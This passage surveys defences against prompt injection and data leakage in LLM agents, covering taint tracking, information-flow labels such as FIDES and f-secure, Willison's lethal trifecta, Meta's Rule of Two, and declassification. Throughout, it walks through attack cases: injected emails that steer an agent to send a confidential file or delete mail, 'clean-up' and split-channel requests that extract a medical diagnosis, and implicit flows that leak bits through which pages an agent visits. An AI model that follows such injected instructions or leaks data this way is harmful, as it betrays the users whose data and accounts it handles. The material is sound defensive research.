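Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models. In 86% of cases in a synthetic test with 14 documents per question, the method identified exactly which of more than 16,000 combinations of documents were sufficient. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right answer in only 2% of cases with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one. On questions about news articles, the mark could be removed in 647 cases, and the method removed it in 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. The mark could also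 be removed in 20 of 40 agent conversations, and the method removed it in 17 of those with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the method less useful by adding distracting text that stops the system from ever removing the mark. The method also can't help with a step that needs the untrusted text. For example, a summary of an outsider's email will always carry a mark because it depends on that email.

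RTBAS extends the idea to tool calls, but it hides text before the model chooses its next action. A screener predicts which parts of the history that action needs. The system combines the marks on those parts and hides everything with a mark stricter than the combined one. If the policy doesn't allow a tool call with the combined mark, the system asks the user.

A good screener would judge the outsider's email irrelevant to the room booking, and the system would hide it, so the booking would carry no mark. If the screener wrongly judged the email relevant, the user would get an unnecessary question, and if it wrongly hid something important, the agent might fail the task. Neither mistake gives a call a cleaner mark than it should have, so RTBAS also offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the screener's accuracy. The protection is coarse, though, because once the screener judges one untrusted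 email relevant, the model can see every other text with the same mark.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. In one, a second language model reads the history and lists the relevant parts. In the other, the agent drafts its action, a small open model reads the draft and the history, and a neural network predicts relevance from the small model's attention. They tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and skipped any suspicious call instead of asking a user.

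- Across 629 attack cases, both versions blocked every attack that broke the policy. One injection escaped tracking because it was in text that carried the user's own trusted label.
- Under attack, the agent completed less than 1% fewer tasks with the language-model screener and 3% fewer with the attention screener, compared with no defence.
- Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%.
- On the Slack tasks, where agents often read untrusted websites and act on them, the completion rate without attacks fell to 22% and 33%.

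In the 37 private-data tasks, unnecessary confirmations fell from 11 to 3 with the language-model screener and to 6 with the attention screener. Each screener also failed to request confirmation in 4 tasks that needed it. Both roughly doubled the cost and time per task in the banking tests. The attention screener may do worse outside AgentDojo, since the researchers trained it on 40 AgentDojo cases.

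The guarantee also depends on the tools labeling data correctly. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends private data to the user and then reads it back, the data loses its private label. The developer has to prevent this, because the tracker can't track what happens inside the tools.

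### Measuring influence without removing the text

Other systems leave the context as it is and estimate which parts affected the output. *GIF* (2026) makes small changes to the numbers that represent a piece of text inside the model and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. A large change suggests that the text strongly influenced the output.

Xu and colleagues show that such measurements can fail when the model is confident. If the model gave the token it wrote a probability of $p$, the signal is scaled by $1 - p$. At $p = 0.999$ the signal shrinks about a thousandfold, even if the text being measured decided the answer. A model that confidently obeys an injected instruction could therefore show almost no measurable influence from it.

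Deleting a piece of text and checking whether the output changes avoids some of this, but it fails if the same content appears twice. If an attacker sent the same instruction in two emails, deleting either one would not change the output, so the test would miss both. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this problem by removing all the untrusted documents at once.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets a threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of real influences. With that share set to 1%, it missed about 1% and removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary marks, depending on the model. The guarantee is statistical and assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Text written specifically to evade the tracker breaks that assumption, so the 1%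 figure doesn't apply to it.

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, estimates which sources influenced the agent's tool calls after the agent has finished. It uses the log to build a graph connecting each source to later tool calls, including calls in later sessions that use something the agent stored in its memory. For each sink, it looks for shared wording or similar meaning between the source and the call. If it finds neither, it removes the source or replaces it with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still make the call.

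Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built from 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. On a score that combines both measures, it reached 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because its developers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it tracks, and FIDES is meant to block calls rather than explain them afterwards. The result is still useful to someone investigating an incident. As a defence, though, NeuroTaint would report a flow only after the agent had made the call, and it misses about one flow in 15 even when no attacker is trying to hide one.

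In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the papers on NeuroTaint, Agent-Sentry and FIDES had not passed peer review, and they recommend giving conclusions in this area less weight.

### Tracing the values in a tool call

Agent-Sentry and PACE focus on checking the values in each tool call, such as an email's recipient, before the call runs. They differ in who records where each value came from.

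*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) requires the agent itself to name the sources it used for every value and state whether it copied the value, derived it from them, or generated it. A classifier compares the resulting pattern with earlier runs and allows the call, blocks it, or marks it as ambiguous. Ambiguous calls go ahead if their sensitive values are on a list of known values and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the rest by comparing the action with the user's request.

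The model that reports the sources has also read the attacker's text, so an injected instruction could tell it to claim that an address came from the user. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust the reports for this reason, but the later checks also use learned patterns or a language model's judgement, so Agent-Sentry's decisions are still estimates. On AgentDojo and a similar test set, AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. It doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as a misleading summary.

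As with any check that only usually works, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.943^{20} \approx 0.69.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and many might fail for the same reason, so the true figure could be lower.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code outside the model to record where data came from. It freezes the values of a proposed call and compares them with values the agent has already seen. A match connects the call to the earlier data and its origin, and a separate check looks for secrets in various encodings. If a recorded path leads from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action, PACE tries to cut that path, often by blocking the call. It also checks whether the action is within the permissions it derived from the user's request.

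Li and colleagues prove that a certified version of PACE separates untrusted data from unsafe actions, but only along the paths it has recorded. Its check for secrets misses paraphrases, translations and values that the model has split into parts, so the guarantee does not cover influence that leaves no matching value.

The version they tested is also not the certified one. It can restore a call that the path check blocked, or repair a call and run it without certifying it again. On eight sets of tests with three families of models, this version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. An automated search for attacks that adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, though with so few targets the true success rate could be around 10%.

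Li and colleagues also ran 1,167 paired cases with parts of PACE switched off. Most of the security gain came from the permission check, which, like Gallo's rule, needs no information about whose text influenced a call.

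## Labels that decide where data may go (information-flow control)

A taint mark can show that an outsider may have influenced a tool call, but it doesn't distinguish between destinations, so an email to the manager and an email to a stranger can carry the same mark. Information-flow control gives each piece of data a label and each destination a limit, and lets the data go there only if its label is within the limit. The labels can cover secrecy as well as trust. Researchers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, partly to handle the case of an honest user running an untrusted program, which is much like a user running an agent.

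### Levels of secrecy and integrity

Anderson's reference monitor lets a program do whatever its user may do. An officer with a top-secret clearance might run a text editor containing hidden code that copies a secret file into a public one. The officer is authorised to read the secret file and write to the public one, so the monitor would allow both steps.

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked on the same Air Force problem, published a model that prevents this. Every program and every file has a secrecy level, and two rules apply:

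- **No read up:** a program may read a file only if its own level is at least as high as the file's.
- **No write down:** a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as its own.

The ban on writing to a lower level stops the editor from leaking data, whatever its hidden code does. Similarly, an agent running at the level of the confidential budget file could not email anyone outside the company, no matter whose instructions it was following.

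These rules protect only secrecy. A program at the public level may still write to a secret file, and could fill it with false information. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity. Under his version, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy, so a trusted agent could never read an outsider's email.

Biba also described a less strict version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read anything but its integrity level then drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Most label-based agents work in a similar way. An agent that reads the outsider's email becomes as untrusted as the email and can no longer take actions that require trust.

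### Denning's lattice and the join

A single ladder of levels can't describe data from two departments that may not see each other's files. In 1976 Dorothy Denning replaced the ladder with a lattice. The labels have an order, in which $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that data labelled $a$ may flow to a place labelled $b$, but some pairs of labels have no order between them. Any two labels also have a join, $a \sqcup b$, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If a program computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

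$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

For agents, the simplest lattice combines two scales. On the integrity scale, trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted, because trusted data can go anywhere that untrusted data can. On the confidentiality scale, public $\sqsubseteq$ secret. The join takes the stricter value on each scale:

$$(\text{trusted}, \text{secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{secret}).$$

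When an agent combines a company's secret budget with a stranger's untrusted web page, the resulting text is both secret and untrusted, so its label is stricter than either source's. Neither source's label is stricter than the other's, so a single scale from safe to dangerous can't represent these labels.

"Secret" is too crude for an office, where different people may read different things. Costa and colleagues also use labels that list a document's permitted readers. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, which therefore has the label $S_1 = \{A,B,C\}$. Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, with the label $S_2 = \{B,C,D\}$. Only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both:

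$$S_1 \sqcup S_2 = S_1 \cap S_2 = \{B,C\}.$$

A label that lists fewer readers is stricter. Integrity labels can list everyone who might have written part of a document. The join of these labels is their union, $\{A,B,C,D\}$, because any of the four might have influenced the combined text.

### Noninterference

Labels are a means of enforcement, but they do not define what a secure system is. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition based on noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

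The test for secrecy in this sense runs a program twice with the same public inputs and different secret ones. Someone who sees only the public outputs must not be able to tell the two runs apart. The test for integrity changes the untrusted inputs and compares the trusted outputs.

Noninterference requires a program's public output to stay the same when only its secret inputs change, so it covers implicit flows, in which the output reveals a secret without copying it. For example, a program that publicly prints "yes" only when a secret number is even violates noninterference, although it copies none of the number's digits.

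### A planner that sees only trusted data

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, applied the integrity half of this theory to agents. Their system, f-secure, has a planner, an executor and a security monitor. The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time, in a fixed format that specifies the tool and its inputs. The executor is ordinary code that runs each step and may call a separate language model to process text. The security monitor labels each output with the join of the input labels and removes untrusted items before the result reaches the planner.

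The monitor filters results item by item, so the planner can still use the items that pass. In one test, a user asked the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. The search found two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker who wanted all the budgets sent to him. The planner saw only the colleagues' emails, which were enough to decide to notify the manager. In the same test, SecGPT (later renamed IsolateGPT) sent the budgets to the attacker. The task needed tools for both reading and sending mail, so the attacker's request looked legitimate.

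Another test shows why the join matters. The user asked the agent to append a file of medical studies from an outside database to her clinical notes, then send the combined file to a doctor. The outside file contained an instruction to send the combined file to an attacker. A system that labelled files by who created them would treat the combined file as the user's own. F-secure labels it trusted $\sqcup$ untrusted = untrusted, and the planner never sees its contents.

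The security guarantee is a version of noninterference. Let $q$ be the user's request and $\pi$ a sequence of steps, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be two collections of information that differ only in their untrusted items. Then

$$\Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2].$$

The definition uses probabilities because a model can plan differently on each run. Outsiders can influence the data the steps process, but they can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely.

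Costa and colleagues object that the working system lets untrusted data affect plans through implicit flows. The published design appears to contain at least one such flow. When a step fails, the monitor calls the planner for a replacement, so an outsider can change the plan by supplying a file that makes a step fail.

On InjecAgent, f-secure blocked every attack with all four models tested, while up to 67.4% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool output in this test as untrusted, so the planner never read an injected instruction and a perfect score was expected. The label checks took less than a millisecond per step. The design's main drawback is that it rules out some tasks. For example, the planner can't read an outsider's email to find out whether it asks for a meeting.

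### How FIDES labels data

FIDES, the Microsoft planner by Costa and colleagues, tracks confidentiality as well as integrity. It can also read untrusted text, but its later actions are then more tightly restricted. FIDES attaches labels to messages, tool calls, each argument of a call, and stored variables. A tool result can have one label or several, so an email's sender and body can have different labels. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.

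Each tool call goes through the following steps:

1. The model requests a call. The call receives the label of the context that produced it, and so does every argument that the model wrote itself. An argument taken from a variable keeps the variable's label.
2. Ordinary code checks these labels against the tool's policy. The tool runs only if the check succeeds.
3. The tool's result receives the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of everything the tool read.
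4. FIDES compares each part of the result with the context. If showing a part to the planner would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner sees the contents.

FIDES shows the planner any further public, untrusted text once the context is untrusted, because hiding it would achieve nothing. The planner can have a quarantined model process a variable, as in the Dual LLM design. It can also read a variable directly, which raises the label of the context for the rest of the conversation.

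*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, calls the two basic policies in FIDES "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

- **Trusted action:** a tool call with consequences may run only if the decision to make it was trusted. In the strict version, every argument must be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow:** a call may send data to a set of recipients $R$ only if they all belong to the data's set of permitted readers $S$, so that $R \subseteq S$.

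Permitted flow alone doesn't stop prompt injection, since an outsider could still make the agent send a message to someone allowed to read it. But permitted flow limits the damage by preventing the agent from sending data to anyone without permission to read it.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues assigned a policy to each tool. Transferring money, deleting an email and changing a password required a trusted action. Sending an email required either a trusted action or a permitted flow, and adding people to a calendar event required both. As tested, the trusted-action check ignored the labels of the arguments, and the permitted-flow check also rejected messages containing an untrusted link, because a link can carry stolen data.

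### The labels in the email example

In the running example, $w$ is the office worker, $m$ is the manager who should receive the summary, $a$ and $b$ are the two colleagues, and $o$ is the outsider who wants the budget file. Suppose the colleagues wrote to the whole team, the outsider wrote only to the worker, and the company trusts its own employees' emails. As in the FIDES tests, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

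| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| The two colleagues' emails | Trusted | $\{a, b, m, w\}$ |
| The outsider's email | Untrusted | $\{o, w\}$ |
| The budget file | Trusted | $\{m, w\}$ |

Consider first an agent that tracks labels but hides nothing. After it reads the three emails, its context is untrusted, and the permitted readers are

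$$\{a, b, m, w\} \cap \{o, w\} = \{w\}.$$

Suppose the model now follows the outsider's instruction, and afterwards returns to the worker's task. Under the policies from the tests, its calls have the following results:

| Call | Trusted action? | Permitted flow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the budget file | Not required | Not required | Runs |
| Email the file to the outsider | No, the context is untrusted | No, $o$ is not in $\{w\}$ | Refused |
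| Email the summary to the manager | No, the context is untrusted | No, $m$ is not in $\{w\}$ | Refused |

Opening the file is harmless by itself, so no policy applies to it. The returned contents are labeled untrusted and readable only by $w$, even though the file itself is trusted and the manager may read it. This stricter label is correct because untrusted, private text influenced the decision to open that file.

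The labels prevent the theft, but they also keep the agent from completing its task. If the outsider had copied the manager in, the permitted readers would be $\{m, w\}$, and the agent could send the summary.

FIDES puts all three emails into variables, because each has a stricter label than the worker's request. (The tested version hid only untrusted data, so it would have shown the planner the colleagues' emails.) The planner uses the quarantined model to produce a summary, which is stored in a variable labelled untrusted and readable only by $w$. The planner then requests an email to the manager with that variable as the body. Sending the summary to the manager still isn't a permitted flow, since the manager is not in $\{w\}$. But the planner has read nothing untrusted, so the call counts as a trusted action and FIDES sends the email.

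The outsider's request for the budget file stays out of the planner's context unless the planner opens the variable that holds the email. If it did so and followed the request, its context would be untrusted, and FIDES would refuse to send the file to the outsider, who is not one of the file's permitted readers.

### An untrusted message to a trusted recipient

Sending untrusted text to the manager is acceptable here because the worker chose both the action and the recipient. The outsider can influence only the wording of the summary. The summary may be misleading, as it may be under the Dual LLM design, but it can't go to anyone else. The manager also learns something from an email that was addressed only to the worker. Costa and colleagues argue that such a release can be assumed to be intentional when the decision comes from a trusted context, and here the worker did ask for it.

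The same reasoning fails for arguments that determine what an action does. In the invoice example from the Dual LLM design, a trusted planner sends a payment to an account number that the quarantined model took from a forged invoice. The tested version of FIDES would allow this payment because the planner's decision is trusted and the check ignores the account number's label. The strict version would block the payment, but it would also block sending the worker's summary.

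Kolluri and colleagues solve this by setting a separate limit for each argument. If $\ell$ is the label of the decision to call a tool, $\ell_i$ the label of argument $i$, and $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ the limits in the tool's policy, the call may run when

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{for every } i.$$

A developer can then require a trusted recipient for an email but accept any body, and require a trusted account number for a payment. A new supplier's number, which appears only on the invoice, would fail the check, and the system could ask the user about it. Kolluri and colleagues regard this as an advantage over agents that ask about every consequential action, since the user reviews only the calls that fail the check.

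### What the choice of tool call reveals

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES's label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of the user's files and mailboxes that contain the same public data, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. Let $g$ be the combined effect of a sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires, for every sequence that the agent carries out,

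$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

In other words, a fixed sequence of calls must have the same public effects whatever the secrets are. But an agent may choose different calls after reading different secrets. If $g_d$ is the effect of the calls it chooses when it starts from $d$, noninterference requires

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g_{d_1}(d_1) =_L g_{d_2}(d_2).$$

Suppose the worker asks her agent to check the confidential budget file and, if the project is over budget, fetch a supplier's public price list. The address of the price list is in a variable labelled public, and the request contains nothing from the file, so explicit secrecy holds. But the agent visits the supplier's website only if the project is over budget, so a supplier who knows what the worker asked can check the visitor log and learn whether it is. The visit is an implicit flow, which noninterference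 forbids.

To prevent such leaks, FIDES would have to block almost every call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret. After opening the budget file, for example, the agent could not fetch any public web page that recorded its visits. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, so FIDES does not prevent these leaks. They point out that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise.

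A single yes-or-no decision reveals little, but these leaks, which they describe as limited, can add up. A choice among 32 public pages can reveal $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, and ten such choices can reveal 50, enough for a short password. An injected instruction could direct the agent to make those choices. A developer who worries about this can treat page visits as consequential actions, which an agent with an untrusted context can't take.

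Explicit secrecy also leaves out side channels, in which an observer learns something from how a program runs. If the agent takes longer or sends larger network packets when a file contains certain information, someone watching the connection may be able to infer that the information is there. The labels apply only to data, so they can't prevent this.

### Simpler rules for developers

Few developers have labels on all their data. Several popular rules of thumb are easier to apply, and each works like a simplified label policy.

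Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and any means of communicating with the outside. This follows quite directly from FIDES's policy for email. FIDES refuses an email when its context is untrusted and some recipient is not a permitted reader:

$$\text{context untrusted} \quad \text{and} \quad R \not\subseteq S.$$

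This can happen only if the agent has read something untrusted, holds data that not everyone may read, and can reach someone who may not read it. These are Willison's three conditions. FIDES checks them before each email, based on what the agent has read. Willison's rule is based on what the agent's tools could ever read or send, so a user can apply it once, when choosing the tools.

The simpler rule also forbids harmless combinations. An agent with all three abilities breaks it even when it only emails a public web page to a friend. But Willison is writing partly for people who connect ready-made tools and can't add label checks to them. A single tool may break the rule. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issues that anyone can write, open private code repositories, and publish changes that revealed their contents. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers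 found this kind of attack. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data left by.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions that do damage without leaking anything. It identifies three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

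The Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of these three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule covers the injected email that tells the assistant Marvin to delete all of the user's mail, because that attack involves all three properties. The lethal trifecta does not cover it, because no data leaves the mailbox.

Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. The third option allows the office worker's task because her manager is a trusted recipient.

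Unlike FIDES's trusted action policy, the Rule of Two lets an agent with untrusted input take actions on its own if it has no sensitive access. Meta's example is a research assistant that fills in web forms from a browser without the user's saved logins. A hostile page could still make it post spam, which Meta acknowledges the rule doesn't address.

An agent may also change its configuration during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. Labels would impose much the same restriction automatically, because the context stays untrusted after the agent has read the web.

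The NCSC post by David C endorses a stricter rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy with people in place of levels. If the context's integrity label lists everyone who may have written part of it, and $Priv(p)$ is the set of things that person $p$ may do, the agent keeps only

$$\bigcap_{p \,\in\, \text{writers}} Priv(p).$$

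Once the outsider's email is in the context, the agent may not open the budget file or send mail from the worker's account. This prevents the theft, but it also stops the agent from emailing the summary. An agent that follows the rule needs a separate, unprivileged model to read outsiders' mail, as in the Dual LLM design.

### Leaks without prompt injection

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied how people get private information out of an agent through ordinary requests. In their main example, Jane Thompson's agent has Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to learn it. The agent's carefully optimised prompt instructs the model to check the sender's identity, ask Mark for consent and wait for his reply whenever someone requests information.

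Their three attacks avoid looking like requests for information:

- **Shared work:** Emily creates a shared page and asks Jane to complete a section with her professional notes. The agent writes about Mark's health there.
- **Clean-up:** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The statements that remain are the true ones.
- **Split channels:** Emily sends an email telling the agent to reply only "completed". A shared page separately tells it to write down the details of Mark's case.

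The researchers ran each attack three times in 105 scenarios and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked. They compared the prompt with their own system, FlowSeal.

| Attack | Leaked with the consent prompt | Leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Two older attacks, which relied on false urgency and impersonation, leaked only 1.9% and 3.0% with the same prompt. The clean-up attack also worked on real Gmail and Notion accounts. It leaked 34.7% of the items under PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a language model judges each flow of information, and none under FlowSeal.

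The clean-up attack is an implicit flow. The agent never writes anything about Mark, so a filter on its messages would find nothing. A label check can stop the attack if it treats each deletion as a message to everyone who can see the page. The agent chose which entries to delete after reading Mark's records, so the deletions carry a label that excludes Emily.

FlowSeal applies Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing data down to a lower security level. Once the agent reads a protected record, ordinary code intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. The code allows messages to people Mark has approved and stops messages to blocked accounts. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and decides whether the text is safe to send. The proof that FlowSeal keeps records confidential therefore assumes that this model never approves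 a text it should block.

Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. It checks labels with ordinary code, although they claim that it leaves enforcement to the language model. It might still fail against these attacks because it assumes that the person giving the agent its task is trustworthy. If a developer passed Emily's message to the planner as the user's request, sharing Mark's diagnosis could count as a trusted action. A policy that also required the data flow to be permitted would block this action.

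FlowSeal's results depend heavily on the model that checks the text. When the checker blocked everything, the shared-work attack leaked 1.3% of the items, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. Every recipient in these tests was unknown, and the simulated people ignored requests for permission. When the checker approved everything, the leak rate rose to 24.9%. With the checker working normally, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. It completed 44.7% with the consent prompt and 75.9% with a simpler prompt that leaked less under all three attacks.

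FlowSeal also withheld a lot of information it should have shared. In a separate test, the people concerned agreed to every request for consent. The agent shared 32.7% of the requested items under FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

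## Permitted exceptions (declassification and endorsement)

If FIDES enforced its reader lists without exception, it would never send the office worker's summary to her manager, because the outsider addressed his email only to her. Strict flow rules forbid much ordinary work like this, so practical systems need exceptions. Declassification means deliberately releasing confidential data, and endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. Both are attractive targets because an attacker who can trigger either one can bypass the label checks.

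### A password check

A login program compares a guess with a stored password and replies "yes" or "no". Noninterference forbids this, because the same guess gets a different reply if the password changes. A login program that satisfied noninterference would have to give everyone the same reply.

The leak is usually tiny. Suppose the password is a six-digit PIN and all million possibilities are equally likely. A wrong guess rules out one of them, which reveals

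$$\log_2 \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{999{,}999} \approx 0.0000014 \text{ bits}.$$

The programmer can therefore reasonably declare the reply public. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, write such a decision as an operator in the program:

$$\text{reply} := \text{declassify}(\text{guess} = \text{password}).$$

The operator changes the label of the result but not its value. Reviewers can find releases by searching the code for the operator, but it doesn't guarantee that a release is harmless. If the program instead told users whether the PIN was higher than their guess, each reply would still be a single "yes" or "no", but it could rule out half the remaining candidates, and an attacker could find the PIN in about twenty guesses.

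### Owners who release their own data

Someone must have the authority to declassify data. In a military system this can be a central office, but that doesn't suit people and companies who don't fully trust each other. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) let each owner of a piece of data release it separately. They call this the decentralised label model in a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*.

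A label in this model contains one policy for each owner, listing the readers that the owner allows. The label $\{o_1: r_1, r_2;\ o_2: r_2, r_3\}$ has two owners, and only $r_2$ may read the data because only $r_2$ is on both lists. Any program may make a label stricter. To loosen a policy, a program needs the authority of that policy's owner, so data from several owners stays confidential until they all agree to release it.

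Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study involving a patient $p$, a hospital $H$, a group of researchers $R$, and the owners $S$ of a statistics package.

1. The patient's record has the label $\{p: p, H\}$, so only the patient and the hospital may read it.
2. A trusted program that acts for the patient produces a version without names or other identifying details. It gives this version the label $\{R: p, R\}$, which puts the researchers in control of it.
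3. The researchers want to use the statistics package, so they relabel the data $\{R: R, S\}$. The package can now read the data but can't release it, because $S$ is a reader and not an owner.
4. The package combines the data with its own confidential database, labelled $\{S: S\}$. The result has the label $\{R: R, S;\ S: S\}$, and only $S$ may read it.
5. The package removes its own policy from the result. This leaves $\{R: R, S\}$, so the researchers can read it.
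6. The researchers remove their policy and publish the study.

The last step is acceptable only if the study has enough patients to hide each individual. The labels can't check that.

If people own the emails they send in the running example, the outsider's email has the label $\{o: o, w\}$, and the worker is only a reader. She couldn't send her manager a summary of it unless the outsider agreed. FIDES's reader lists don't name an owner, and FIDES lets the worker's own request justify the release. That rule is sensible for office mail, since few people expect to be consulted before a colleague summarises their message. It is much less suitable for a case like Mark Evans's diagnosis, where the decision should belong to the person the record describes. FlowSeal's requests for consent are closer to the decentralised model in this respect.

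### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Authority to declassify isn't enough if an attacker can influence the program that has it. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a property that rules this out. Myers and colleagues explain it with one line of code, in which $z$ is secret and $y$ is public:

$$\text{if } x \text{ then } y := \text{declassify}(z).$$

An attacker who can change $x$ decides whether the program releases the secret, and one who can change $z$, perhaps by having another secret copied into it, decides which secret the program releases. The declassification is robust if the attacker can do neither. An attacker who interferes with a robust program learns no more than one who only watches it, so a reviewer only needs to check the releases that happen when nobody attacks.

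The theft of the budget file fails both parts of this test, because the outsider's email causes the agent to send a file and determines which one. FIDES prevents the theft by allowing such a release only if the decision came from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues describe this as a form of robust declassification.

It is a loose form, though, because the quarantined model reads the outsider's email together with the two colleagues' emails. An injection in the outsider's email could make the model include a colleague's remark that it would otherwise have left out of the summary. The outsider can therefore influence which of the colleagues' information the manager sees, although he can't choose who receives the summary.

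The password check isn't strictly robust either, because the guess may come from an attacker and different guesses reveal different things. Myers and colleagues found strict robustness too restrictive for many useful programs and added an endorsement operation. A login program can endorse the guess and then compare it with the password. Under the resulting guarantee, qualified robustness, untrusted data has limited control over what the program releases.

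Perl's pattern matches are also a kind of endorsement, since they remove a taint mark. For agents, Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run a document through a detector for injected instructions and label it trusted if it passes. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. An attacker who fooled the detector would have their document labelled trusted, a status FIDES normally reserves for the user's own request.

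### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

An agent can choose its tool calls in advance for a data-independent task, but not for a data-dependent one, where the right calls depend on what it reads. Costa and colleagues sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo by hand and noted which data-independent tasks need a quarantined model to process text.

| Kind of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
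|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If the file is untrusted, reading it gives the planner a context that blocks the payment, unless an exception is made.

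Some data-dependent tasks need only a small exception. Suppose a user asks her agent to check her three latest emails and, if one asks for a meeting, add it to her calendar. FIDES can handle the request in five calls:

1. The planner requests the emails, and FIDES stores them in a variable.
2. The planner has the quarantined model check whether they contain a request for a meeting. It specifies that the answer must be true or false.
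3. The planner opens the answer and reads that one word.
4. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants. FIDES stores these in another variable.
5. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

The second call uses constrained decoding, in which the software running the model lets it choose only tokens that fit the requested type. Even a model that fully obeys an injected instruction can therefore answer only true or false. After the third call, the planner's context still contains one untrusted word, so a strict policy would refuse to create the event. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that allows the event, since a single true or false is unlikely to carry out a prompt injection.

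The details that pass unread can be more dangerous than the true-or-false answer. An outsider's email could make the quarantined model list the outsider as a participant and copy a colleague's confidential message into the event's description. If the calendar tool emails an invitation to each participant, the outsider would receive the message. Costa and colleagues tested a policy for creating events that doesn't check the participants' label when the decision is trusted, so it would permit this if the true-or-false answer counted as trusted. A policy that also required a trusted list of participants would block it. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar rule for sending messages, in which the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be.

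### How much an answer can carry

FIDES's design adds the type of an answer to its label. The types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[a, b, c] \sqsubseteq \text{string}.$$

A true-or-false answer based on an untrusted public web page has the label ((untrusted, public), bool). A policy can allow data with this label to be used in a consequential action and still block free text from the same page.

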